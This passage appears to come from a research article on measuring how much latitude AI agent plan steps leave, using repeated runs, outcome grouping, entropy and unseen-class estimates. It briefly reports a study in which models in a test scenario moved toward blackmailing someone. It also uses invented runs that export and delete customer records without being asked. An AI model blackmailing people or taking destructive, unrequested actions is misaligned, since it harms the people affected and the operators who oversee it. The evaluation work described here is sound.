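The history should come from a real run, because a model may react differently to text it would not have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were on their way to blackmailing someone in a test scenario. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage the blackmail had little effect on the outcome, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects. The experiment used reasoning text without tools, but it is a reason for caution with invented histories.

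### Where a run begins and ends

The state may need to be saved earlier than just before the step being tested. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that issues a refund it shouldn't have. The agent decided on the refund one action before the tool call that issued it, so redrawing the call alone would miss the decision. Similarly, an executor may read the whole plan at the start and write "inactive = no login for 12 months" in its notes. Every run from a state saved after that will use twelve months, so the period will look settled although the plan never mentions it. A tester should therefore search the saved history for such decisions and save the state before any that turn up.

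The end point matters because every action after the starting point varies too. Shah found that redrawing an irrelevant early action seems to change the outcome, because the decisive later action is redrawn as well. If runs of the archiving step continue into "Email the affected customers", two runs that archived the same accounts may end up in different classes because their emails differ. A natural place to stop is when the executor reports that the step is complete, or after a fixed number of actions if it never does. Stopping there hides some consequences. If a later step reactivates customers who reply, the difference between flagging and deleting may become obvious only then.

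Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, sample only the next action. They generate four or eight candidates from the same history, and a second model picks the one to execute. This uses fewer resources because it needs no copies of the environment, but a plan step usually takes several actions. If every run starts the archiving step by listing the tables, a sample of first actions contains no information about the idle period.

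Few studies seem to restart an agent partway through a task. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from it, and the other found three. The work described here looks for the causes of failures, new failures or better actions, not for latitude.

### Questions, refusals and irreversible actions

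Some runs will end with a question, such as "Should I count accounts as inactive after six months or twelve?" A pass-or-fail grader would probably count this as a failure, and comparing databases would group it with runs that found nothing to archive. But the executor has named a choice the step left open, which is more direct evidence of latitude than a difference a reviewer has to interpret. Suppose six runs flag the accounts after twelve months and four ask about the period. If the tester drops the four, the remaining runs form one outcome class and the step appears to leave little latitude.

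Runs that ask a question should therefore be classed separately from other runs, with a different class for each choice they ask about. Each run's record should include the text of the question and whatever the executor had already changed. These classes should not add to the latitude, because asking isn't a way of archiving an account. A reviewer has to check the questions against the context, because they can be needless, for example if a policy file already gives the answer.

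If the tester answers the question and lets the run continue, the rest of the run shows how the executor carries out a clarified step, which can also be useful. Nakash and colleagues return to the state just before a customer's message, generate three alternative messages and continue with the one least similar to the original. A tester could similarly return to the state just before the answer and continue once with "six months" and once with "twelve months" to see how much the rest of the run depends on the choice.

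When the executor refuses a step, its reason should be recorded, because a refusal can come from the environment or from how the executor read the step. "I don't have permission to change this table" is about the environment, while "I won't delete customer data without a backup" suggests that the executor took archiving to include deletion, which the plan's author may not have had in mind.

Steps with irreversible actions need to be repeated in a simulated environment, because restoring a database doesn't undo a sent email or a payment. Luan and colleagues state that their replay method is reliable only if relevant external state is reset, isolated or restored. Shah uses simulated tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. Copying the environment can also be difficult. Bhandari and colleagues point out that when an agent works on a user's own computer, it is unclear where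 parallel copies would come from.

A simulation should also offer the same options as the real system. If the simulated database has no export function, no run can export and delete, so the results will omit a choice the agent might make in the real system.

### Tests of sameness and what they miss

Two runs of the same step rarely match word for word, so a tester has to decide which differences to ignore.

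The strictest test counts two runs as the same only if they call the same tools in the same order with the same arguments. It separates runs for trivial reasons, such as an extra look at the list of tables. *UProp* (2025), a study of uncertainty in agents' decisions, uses a looser test for short commands. It measures how similar they are as strings, because using another model to compare their meanings at every decision would cost too much. However, similar strings can have very different effects. Changing "idle 6 months" to "idle 9 months" alters one character but could change the number of customers selected by hundreds.

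One test counts two runs as the same if they call **the same tools in the same order**, whatever the arguments, so it groups the six-month and twelve-month runs together. If an executor does everything through a command line, this test may not tell any runs apart, because flagging and deleting are then both calls to the same tool.

Comparing only the tool calls' arguments, such as the idle period, shows when runs used different cut-offs. But it misses the difference between flagging and deleting if each has its own tool. It also treats "12 months" and "1 year" as different unless someone converts them to a common form.

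The **same final state** test compares what each run leaves behind, such as the database and files, regardless of the steps taken. Timestamps and automatically generated numbers would make every run unique, so the tester has to exclude them. The test misses emails and other effects outside the saved state. It also counts runs that applied different rules as the same if those rules happened to select the same accounts.

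**Same behaviour on test inputs.** Researchers can run generated programs on many inputs and group those whose outputs match, as Richter and Papadakis did. An agent's run is harder to apply to new inputs. If the executor wrote a database query, a tester can run it on another database, but if the executor changed 312 accounts by their customer numbers, the record of the run contains no rule to apply.

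The choice of inputs also matters. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) built 40 programming tasks, each with one open choice and two reference programs that differ only in that choice. Three models wrote 600 sets of tests for the tasks, and in 42.7% of the sets no test distinguished the two programs. Mitsui's remedy is to name the open choice first, construct two programs that differ on it, and keep only an input on which they behave differently. For the idle period, a suitable input would be an account last used ten months ago.

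A person or a language model can read two runs and decide whether they did the same thing. This is probably the only practical test for a step like "Write each customer a short thank-you note", where every run produces different words. Semantic entropy, which measures spread across groups of answers with the same meaning, also depends on such judgments. But a judge may overlook one number in a long record, or trust the executor's summary instead of checking its actions.

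### One batch of runs under several tests

Suppose a database has 312 accounts idle for more than twelve months, none idle for between nine and twelve, and 228 idle for between six and nine. Eight invented runs of the archiving step go as follows.

| Run | Accounts the executor searched for | What it did with them |
|---|---|---|
| A | Idle for 12 months | Flagged them |
| B | Idle for 12 months | Flagged them |
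| C | Idle for 12 months, after first listing the tables | Flagged them |
| D | Idle for 9 months | Flagged them |
| E | Idle for 6 months | Flagged them |
| F | Idle for 12 months | Moved them to an archive table |
| G | Idle for 12 months | Exported them to a file and deleted them |
| H | None | Asked which period to use |

Run H goes into a class of its own. The other seven fall into between one and six outcome classes, depending on the test.

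| Test | Groups | Outcome classes |
|---|---|---|
| Identical tool calls | AB, C, D, E, F, G | 6 |
| Same tools in the same order | ABDE, C, F, G | 4 |
| Same idle period | ABCFG, D, E | 3 |
| Same final state | ABCD, E, F, G | 4 |
| Same final state after adding an account idle for ten months | ABC, D, E, F, G | 5 |
| Same answer from a judge to "Did this run archive the inactive accounts?" | ABCDEFG | 1 |

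Comparing tools in order and comparing final states both give four classes, but the classes contain different runs. The tool comparison groups the six-month run with the twelve-month runs, although the six-month run flagged 228 more customers, and it separates a run that differed only in looking at the list of tables. Comparing final states gets both right, but it still treats the nine-month run as equal to the twelve-month runs, and their results will match only until the database contains an account idle for ten months. With the judge's question, the step appears to have no latitude. The number of outcome classes therefore means little unless the tester also reports which test produced it.

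### Tool sequences and arguments in practice

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measures how closely repeated runs agree in the tools they call and the arguments they pass. Six models each ran 19 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings or calculating the value of stock, ten times at temperature one, for 1,140 runs in total. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so tool failures could not explain the differences between runs.

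The study's tool-sequence similarity uses the same formula as Rabanser and colleagues' order-based trajectory consistency, and is 1 if every pair of runs used the same tools in the same order. Argument consistency compares the calls at the same position in two runs, dividing the number of argument values they share by the number of distinct values across both calls. Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69, so the agents usually chose the same tools but often filled in the arguments differently.

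Only similarity in tool sequences predicted success. Agents succeeded in 90.2% of runs where that similarity was at least 0.90, and in 61.2% where it was lower. The correlation with success was 0.32 for tool sequences and 0.12 for arguments, the latter not statistically significant (p = 0.31). Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign, citing a contact search for "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another.

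Many of the differences were probably harmless, but they can still matter when measuring latitude, because an argument such as the idle period can contain the choice that a step left open.

The grading made differences in arguments unlikely to affect success. For the task "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the grader accepted a call to the calendar tool with any arguments. It also required certain tools for success, so a run that skipped one of them both failed and lowered the similarity of the tool sequences. Part of the link between tool sequences and success therefore comes from the grading. The correlation between arguments and success is also imprecise. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.35, so arguments might predict success about as well as tool sequences do.

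The measure also gives every argument the same weight. Suppose a call has five arguments. If two runs differ only in the idle period, which affects customers, they share four of six distinct values and score 0.67. If they use the same period but word a comment and a title differently, they share three of seven and score 0.43, which is lower even though the difference is harmless.

Yagubyan's results suggest that unclear instructions make runs differ mainly in their arguments. Argument consistency averaged 0.52 on four deliberately ambiguous tasks and 0.72 on the others, while tool-sequence similarity fell only from 0.89 to 0.79. Four tasks is a small sample, and argument consistency also drops when runs call different tools at the same position. Still, ignoring arguments as noise would discard much of the evidence about latitude. In 60% of cases where runs differed, the first difference came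 within the first two tool calls, so stopping after two calls would miss the other 40%.

### Translating requirements into logic

A computer can sometimes check exactly whether two translations of a software requirement mean the same thing. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) applied their system, VeriMed, to 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each requirement into a logical formula five times at temperature one. For each pair of translations, a solver (a program that searches for values that make a formula true) looked for a machine state that one formula allows and the other forbids. If none exists, the formulas mean the same thing, however differently they are written.

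Twelve of the 64 requirements, or 18.8%, produced more than one distinct formula. The solver returned an example for each difference. Two requirements set air limits for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations differed on a flow of exactly 200 mL/min. The model then used these examples to rewrite the unclear requirements, and afterwards all translations of each one matched.

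Two of the paper's other figures conflict with this design. Five translations can produce at most five distinct formulas, but the paper lists 14 for one requirement and six for two others. If all translations agreed for 52 of the 64 requirements, at least 81% of all pairs should agree, but the paper reports 44%. The count of twelve may still be right, but it needs checking against the original translations.

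Translations of a rewritten requirement can agree even if the rewriting changed its meaning. One original requirement had a pump deliver an anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The rewritten version mentions only the set rate, so the translations agree partly because the model removed an option. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they don't directly measure whether a formula matches what the author intended. Some disagreements may also come from the vocabulary of the formulas. When a requirement says that the dialyzer "will be bypassed", the translator has to relate this to separate variables for bypass mode and disconnection, a distinction the English sentence doesn't make.

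This suggests an additional test for plan steps that takes little effort. A tester could ask the executor several times to write down the exact condition for an inactive account, and have a program compare the answers without touching a database. The method suits conditions better than actions, because VeriMed's formulas describe the state of a machine at one moment and only approximate requirements about what happens over time. Much of a plan concerns the order of events. What an executor writes down may also differ from what it would do with tools.

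### Choosing the test by consequences

Latitude counts *relevantly* different executions, and relevance depends largely on who has to live with the result, which is a good reason to let the plan's owner choose the test. Suppose the owner of the customer database cares about whether any record leaves the database and whether the executor archives anyone who was active in the past twelve months. The seven runs that acted then form three classes. The runs that flagged or moved accounts after nine or twelve months belong together, the six-month run is separate because it archived 228 more recent customers, and the run that exported and deleted is separate because records left the database. These three classes are more useful to an approver than six classes of tool calls because their practical meaning is obvious. A program can check both conditions automatically.

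But the owner has to know the important consequences in advance, and one purpose of repeated runs is to find choices nobody has thought of. If one run flags the right accounts and also emails all 312 customers, the owner's two conditions put it in the same class as a run that emailed no one. The conditions also depend on the data, since the nine-month rule passes only because no customer currently falls between nine and twelve months. People may also care about different consequences, as when the company's privacy officer minds where an exported file goes and the database administrator doesn't. And someone who wants a plan approved could pick a coarse test that makes every step look tight.

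A reasonable compromise is to group the runs by final state and outside effects, such as emails, and show the owner one run from each group. The owner can then merge groups whose differences don't matter, and the tester can record each merger and the reason for it. In the example, the owner would see four runs instead of seven and would probably merge flagging with moving. This takes more of the owner's time than a fixed checklist, and a step with dozens of final states may need a coarser grouping first. But the owner sees the unexpected email before deciding whether it matters.

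## Turning repeated runs into a number

After a tester groups the runs in a batch, the result is a list of class sizes. Suppose an executor carries out "Archive the inactive customer accounts" 20 times in a context without a policy file, so all twelve combinations of idle period and operation are permitted. The invented results are as follows.

| Outcome class | Runs |
|---|---|
| Flagged accounts idle for 12 months | 9 |
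| Moved accounts idle for 12 months to an archive table | 6 |
| Flagged accounts idle for 6 months | 3 |
| Exported accounts idle for 12 months to a file, then deleted them | 1 |
| Flagged accounts idle for 24 months | 1 |

Several formulas turn such a list into one number, and they can rank the same steps in different orders.

### Five measures of spread

The simplest measure is the number of classes seen, which is 5. It comes closest to measuring latitude because it counts each class once, however often the class occurs. But it depends heavily on the number of runs, since more runs can add classes and never remove them.

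The largest class contains 9 of the 20 runs, or 45%. This share shows how predictable the executor is, but it doesn't reflect what happened in the other eleven runs. It would still be 45% if those runs had all differed from one another.

The chance that two runs differ is the share of pairs that don't match. Twenty runs form 190 pairs, of which 36 + 15 + 3 = 54 match, so the chance is 136/190, or 0.72. Squaring each outcome's share of the runs and subtracting the sum from 1 gives 0.68, which is too low because it includes comparisons of a run with itself. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, a method for measuring how consistently agents act, prove that the share of matching pairs is right on average, whatever the number of runs. The result from any one batch can still be off by a fair amount, with a standard error of about 0.07 for 20 runs of an executor with these probabilities.

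Richter and Papadakis use a finer version for generated programs. They measure the chance that two programs give different outputs on a randomly chosen test input, so a pair that disagrees only on rare inputs hardly raises the score.

Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to predict the class of the next run. A class with share *p* contributes *p* × log₂(1/*p*), and the entropy is the sum of these contributions, in bits. Two equally common classes give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and a single class gives 0. In the example, the five classes contribute 0.52, 0.52, 0.41, 0.22 and 0.22, for a total of 1.88 bits.

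An entropy of 1.88 bits is hard to interpret intuitively, so it helps to convert it into an effective number of classes, which is 2 to the power of the entropy. Here that is 2^1.88, or about 3.7, so the runs are as unpredictable as if the executor chose evenly among about 3.7 classes.

The table compares this batch with four other invented batches of 20 runs.

| Class sizes | Classes | Largest share | Chance that two runs differ | Entropy in bits | Effective classes |
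|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 19, 1 | 2 | 95% | 0.10 | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| 10, 10 | 2 | 50% | 0.53 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 16, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 80% | 0.37 | 1.12 | 2.2 |
| 9, 6, 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 45% | 0.72 | 1.88 | 3.7 |

Two randomly chosen runs are more likely to differ in an even split between two classes than in the batch with one dominant class and four classes of one run each, but the even split has lower entropy. Entropy gives more weight to rare classes than pairwise comparison does, and the class count gives them the most weight.

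The list of class sizes is more useful to an approver than any of these numbers and takes no more space. If a team needs a single figure to compare steps, the chance that two runs differ is probably the best choice, because it is easy to understand and its average doesn't depend on the number of runs. Entropy is hard to compare across batches of different sizes because its maximum is 3.32 bits for ten runs and 4.32 for twenty.

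### Rare executions and latitude

Suppose the shares in the 20-run example are the executor's exact probabilities, and the executor then gains a sixth permitted behaviour, such as exporting and deleting accounts after only three months, with a probability of 1%. The latitude the executor displays rises from five classes to six, while the entropy rises from 1.88 to 1.94 bits and the effective number of classes from 3.7 to 3.8. If the new behaviour instead has a probability of 0.1%, the effective number rises by only about 0.02.

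A rare class of outcome adds little to the entropy. Its contribution, *p* × log₂(1/*p*), shrinks towards zero as *p* does, because the greater surprise of a rare class doesn't make up for its rarity. That is reasonable in a measure of predictability, but latitude is about what the step's wording allows. A permitted deletion counts fully towards latitude even if this executor makes it only once in a thousand runs, and a later executor may make it every time.

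None of the five measures reflects the consequences of a run either. If the largest class and the export-and-delete class swapped labels, every figure would stay the same, even though nine runs would have removed customer records instead of one.

### Semantic entropy

Most research on the entropy of repeated samples concerns answers to questions. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to detect when a language model is unsure of its answer. It takes three steps:

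1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A smaller language model makes this judgment, with the question as context.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy of the totals.

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Once the two versions of Paris are in one group, it falls to 0.33. (Kuhn and colleagues use natural logarithms. In bits, the figures are 1.36 and 0.47.)

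The third step requires the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, which a provider may not disclose. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore includes a discrete version that uses the share of sampled answers in each group instead. This version gave 1.88 bits for the archiving step.

Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and used the entropy to predict which answers were wrong. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning averaged 0.69. The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the full one.

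These results show that semantic entropy can detect some wrong answers, which is a different task from measuring latitude. Most of the questions had one right answer, so several meanings in a batch suggested an error. For a plan step, several outcome classes may all be acceptable. Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model makes every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on common misconceptions, which models tend to repeat confidently, and reported an AUROC of only 0.58.

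When Farquhar and colleagues sampled new sentences for a biography, the sentences often covered different subjects, such as family in one sample and profession in the next. They therefore split each biography into separate claims, wrote a question for each claim, and computed the entropy of the answers to each question. This part of their method could be useful for plan steps.

A tester can do the same with the choices inside a step. In the 20-run example, 16 runs used twelve months, three used six and one used twenty-four, which gives 0.88 bits for the idle period. Thirteen runs flagged the accounts, six moved them and one exported and deleted them, which gives 1.14 bits for the operation. The executor's interpretation of "archive" varied more than its interpretation of "inactive". An approver can act on this comparison more easily than on the combined 1.88 bits.

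### Entropy of tool calls and actions

Semantic entropy has done less well in work on agents, which is closer to plan steps. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested it on calls to software functions, with ten samples from each of eight fairly small models. On all their answerable tasks combined, semantic entropy predicted wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.72. A score computed from the probability of a single answer reached 0.76 with only one sample.

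For these scores, Ye and colleagues grouped calls only if their text was identical, because the usual test, which checks whether two texts imply each other, had worked badly on function calls. Comparing the calls' parsed structure instead, which ignores differences such as spacing, consistently improved the methods that use several samples. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that entropy over actions needs a task-specific rule for which actions count as the same.

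The probability score takes less compute and works well for blocking doubtful calls, but it is less helpful for measuring latitude. A low probability shows that the model might have done something else, without showing what. Repeated runs produce the actual alternatives, which an approver can check against the step's wording.

Ma and colleagues sorted runs into classes by their whole sequence of actions. They ran three models ten times per task in three simulated environments. In AppWorld, where agents operate apps through code, the discrete entropy of the sequences predicted success about as well as chance, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.53. Nearly every run of a long task may be unique under such a strict test, which would put the entropy close to its maximum for easy and hard tasks alike.

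The paper's own method finds points where several runs reached the same situation and compares the next action each run took. In one household task, "put some saltshaker on cabinet", five of ten runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 20 agreed on the first action, a score of 0.44. The runs later converged on identical final actions and all ten succeeded, so the early spread was harmless. Averaged over all models and environments, the combined score predicted success with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.63 for the entropy of whole sequences.

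Predicting success on whole tasks doesn't validate the method as a measure of latitude. But the method shows where the runs diverge, which can help an approver find the words that left the choice open. In the archiving step, runs that first differ at the database query would suggest that "inactive" was open to interpretation, while runs that differ only after the query would suggest that "archive" was.

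### Outcome classes that no run has shown

The observed shares of a batch add up to 1, so they leave no probability for classes that haven't appeared. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the study of this missing probability to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Their Good–Turing estimate is the number of classes seen exactly once, *f*₁, divided by the number of runs, *n*. The archiving batch has two such classes, so the estimated probability that the next run falls in a new class is 2/20, or 10%.

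Of the 20 runs, 18 share a class with at least one other run, and the other two are each alone in their class. If either of those two had come last, its class would have been new. The next run should therefore have about a 2 in 20 chance of falling in a class not yet seen.

With only 20 runs, the estimate is very rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the estimate's average squared error as about 0.61/*n* in the worst case. For *n* = 20, that is a typical error of about 17 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. A general guarantee quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) doesn't help with so few runs, because at 95% confidence it allows an error of more than 100 percentage points.

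Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in an area from a limited sample. Common species carry almost no information about the ones nobody has seen, as *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains, so the estimates rely on the rare ones. A widely used estimate, Chao1, adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number of observed classes, where *f*₂ is the number of classes seen exactly twice. The archiving batch has no class of two, which would mean dividing by zero. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* gives a bias-corrected version that avoids this:

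estimated classes = observed classes + *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / (2(*f*₂ + 1))

For the archiving batch, this gives 5 + 2 × 1 / 2 = 6. The uncorrected estimate was designed as a lower bound, so "probably at least six" is a safer reading. The estimate is also unstable in small batches. A 21st run would lower it to 5 if it repeated one of the two rare classes, or raise it to 9 if it produced a new class.

Both methods are sensitive to how the tester groups the runs. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that if paraphrases remain in separate groups, more groups have a single member and the Good–Turing estimate is too high. A stray lookup or timeout that puts a run in its own group would inflate the estimate for a plan step in the same way.

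### Estimating the size of the semantic alphabet

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas to language models. The semantic alphabet size is the number of different meanings a model would eventually give in answer to a question. Suppose the second most common meaning is half as likely as the most common one, the third is a third as likely, and so on. Ten samples should then miss at least one meaning when there are more than four, and the entropy of the sample tends to be too low.

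The Good–Turing estimate can be converted into a number of classes, *kn*/(*n* − *f*₁), where *k* is the number of observed classes, *n* is the number of runs and *f*₁ is the number of classes seen only once. The archiving batch gives 5 × 20/18, or about 5.6. This assumes that unseen classes are about as likely, on average, as seen ones, but they are usually rarer. If the missing 10% of probability were made up of behaviours with a 1% probability each, there would be ten more classes rather than about 0.6.

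The formula divides by zero when every sample has a different meaning. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate, based on how strongly the answers in each pair imply each other. The hybrid uses the second estimate alone when all meanings differ, and otherwise takes the larger of the two.

An older entropy correction by Chao and Shen also uses the estimated share of probability already seen. It multiplies each observed share by that estimate, here 0.9, and then gives more weight to classes that a batch of this size could easily have missed. For the archiving batch, it raises the entropy from 1.88 to 2.12 bits and the effective number of classes from 3.7 to about 4.3.

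McCabe and colleagues replaced the 0.9 with a value from their hybrid estimate. They tested the result on five models of up to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions, comparing estimates from ten answers with the entropy of 100 answers. On biomedical questions, the new correction cut the mean squared error by more than half for all five models. Because 100 answers can also miss rare meanings, the comparison makes the estimates look slightly more accurate than they are. McCabe and colleagues also stress that such scores indicate diversity of meaning and don't directly measure factual error. This makes the scores more suitable for plan steps than their usual use suggests.

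### What the corrections estimate

The archiving step has a latitude of twelve, but Chao1 estimates six. Some of the gap may come from having only 20 runs, but more runs might not close it, because these methods estimate how many classes the executor would produce if the tester kept sampling. If the executor never uses a three-month period, no formula based on its runs can account for that option.

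Lowering the temperature usually reduces all the estimates, even though the plan's wording stays the same. The estimates can also exceed the step's latitude because they include outcomes that violate the wording. A reviewer can remove observed classes that violate it, but nobody can check whether the wording permits a class that is estimated but unseen.

The corrections do help a tester decide whether to do more runs. If the Good–Turing figure is high, the next few runs will probably show something new and are worth doing. If it is low, the tester has probably seen most of what this executor does, and a different executor, or a person thinking about the wording, is likely to be a better source of further readings.

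### When every run agrees

If all runs fall in one class, the corrections stop being useful. No class has exactly one member, so Good–Turing gives an unseen probability of zero and Chao1 gives one class, whether there were ten runs or a thousand. A bound on the unseen probability is more informative here.

Let *ε* be the combined probability of everything the executor might do other than the observed behaviour. One run misses all of these alternatives with probability 1 − *ε*, and *k* independent runs all miss them with probability (1 − *ε*)ᵏ. To call the alternatives excluded, the tester wants this to be no more than some small *δ*, such as 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *ε*)ᵏ ≤ *δ*, and reversing the inequality because log(1 − *ε*) is negative, gives the number of runs needed:

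*k* = log *δ* / log(1 − *ε*), rounded up

This is the formula Richter and Papadakis use for generated programs. With *δ* = 5%, it gives the following limits.

| Identical runs | Combined probability of alternatives excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | Above about 45% |
| 10 | Above about 26% |
| 20 | Above about 14% |
| 59 | Above about 5% |
| 299 | Above about 1% |

Ten identical runs are therefore weak evidence. An executor with five alternative readings, each with a probability of 5%, would still produce ten identical runs about 6% of the time. The 95% means that if the combined probability of the alternatives were above the limit, ten identical runs would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not the chance that the combined probability is below the limit.

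The bound, like the estimates, applies only to this executor's behavior. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) warns that a model may settle on one reading of an ambiguous question and so appear certain.

### Cost and early stopping

For small *ε*, about 3/*ε* runs are needed at 95% confidence, so halving the limit doubles the number of runs. A plan with 15 steps would need about 4,500 runs to reach a limit of 1% on every step, or 150 hours of agent time at two minutes per run. Richter and Papadakis put the price of 300 samples at roughly a dollar for each short programming task, and a run that uses tools on a copied database will probably cost more. Few teams would do this for a whole plan, though it may be worthwhile for a step that can delete customer records.

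Stopping early saves much of this cost. Richter and Papadakis draw programs one at a time and stop when one behaves differently from the first or the budget runs out. With the probabilities in the 20-run example, a second class of behavior would appear after 2.5 runs on average. If the executor had a single alternative with a probability of 10%, the average would be about ten runs. Only steps where every run behaves the same use the full budget, so most of the money is spent on steps that appear to have little latitude.

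A tester who stops at the first disagreement learns that the executor does more than one thing, but can't use the batch to measure spread, because the last run always differs from the rest. If the first two runs differ, the estimated entropy is 1 bit and the estimated chance that two runs differ is 1, even if the executor behaves the same way 95% of the time. To measure spread, the tester needs a new batch with a size fixed in advance.

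The tester should also check why the differing run differed before ending the sampling. If the only cause was a tool call that timed out, they should set that run aside and continue.

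## Variation that does not come from the wording

Runs of a step can differ even when its wording is clear. Some causes, such as timeouts, are easy to recognise in the record of a run, but others are less obvious. The program samples tokens at random, the provider's servers round numbers differently from one moment to the next, the environment changes slightly, and executors make mistakes on difficult steps. Before attributing the spread to the wording, a tester needs to know how much spread would remain if the wording were clear.

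### Token sampling and rounding on the server

Random token sampling can cause slips, such as a wrong date in a query, as well as different readings of the step. Lowering the temperature tends to reduce both.

Some variation remains even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Under these conditions, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for only 50% of the college mathematics questions. On a set about humorous misspellings of band and film names, it did so for 95.2% of the questions, but its ten responses did not match word for word on any question. Those models are old and the questions required no tools, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. But Atil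 and colleagues also found that longer responses were less stable, and an agent's run is usually much longer than an answer to a multiple-choice question.

When they ran the smallest of their models on their own machines without the usual optimisations for speed, its responses were identical every time. This suggests that the way providers serve their models is one cause of the variation. In a 2025 analysis quoted by Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab concluded that responses vary mainly because the load on a server keeps changing, and with it the number of requests the server processes together.

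The size of this batch matters because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it gets 100, because both sums round down. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first and then adds 100, it gets 101. A server may order its additions differently for a large batch than for a small one, and if two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference in rounding can change which one ranks higher.

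*Beyond Reproducibility*, a 2026 study, measured this effect on token probabilities across several models, batch sizes and types of hardware. The effect was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding therefore matters most when more than one token is reasonably likely. If an executor gives "six months" and "twelve months" similar probabilities, rounding may determine which one it writes, and the resulting spread still reflects a choice that the step left open. But a model can also give similar probabilities to two phrasings that mean the same thing.

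### How small differences grow

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes a case in which a difference in the model's own phrasing led to opposite results. The task was to change how a class in the web framework Django handles iteration. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero interpreted the instruction the same way and began with the same 93 tokens. One continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

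The study covers 60,000 runs. Three models, each in two agent programs, attempted the 500 software problems of the SWE-Bench-Verified benchmark ten times at temperature zero and ten times at their usual temperature. The best and worst of ten runs through the benchmark differed in success rate by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation at temperature zero was as high as 1.8 points and never lower than at the usual temperature. Runs did stay identical for longer at temperature zero. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 at the usual temperature to token 56 at temperature zero, which is still very early in a run.

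These ranges look small because they average over 500 problems. In one of the two agent programs, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@5 (at least one success in five runs) of 52.9% and a pass^5 (success in all five) of 15.5%. The difference means that on about 37% of the problems, a batch of five runs would contain both successes and failures. Some problem descriptions may have been unclear, and the study doesn't estimate how much of the variation came from them.

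In the other program, lowering DeepSWE-preview's temperature from its usual setting to zero also reduced the share of problems it solved from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who switches to temperature zero to reduce noise may therefore get an executor that fails more often.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use a statistic called the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to show how much of the variation in results comes from repeating the same task:

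ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

Variance between tasks is large if an agent nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on others, while variance within tasks is large if it often succeeds on a task in one run and fails on the same task in the next. An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.3 means that 70% of the variance is within tasks.

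GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, each attempted every question in GAIA 64 times. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o succeeded in 6.6% of runs and had an ICC of 0.304, while GPT-5 succeeded in 44.2% and had an ICC of 0.629. On the two easier levels, GPT-5's ICC was between 0.745 and 0.774. On FRAMES, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, ICC ranged from about 0.50 to 0.71 across models.

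Mustahsan and colleagues list ambiguous instructions as one source of variance within tasks, along with token sampling, tool errors, rate limits and the scoring of answers. The ICC does not separate these sources. GAIA's designers aimed for questions with short, unambiguous answers, so most of the variance within tasks on GAIA probably comes from something other than wording. The ICC also can't describe a single plan step, because with only one step there is no variance between tasks.

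### Clear steps that are hard to carry out

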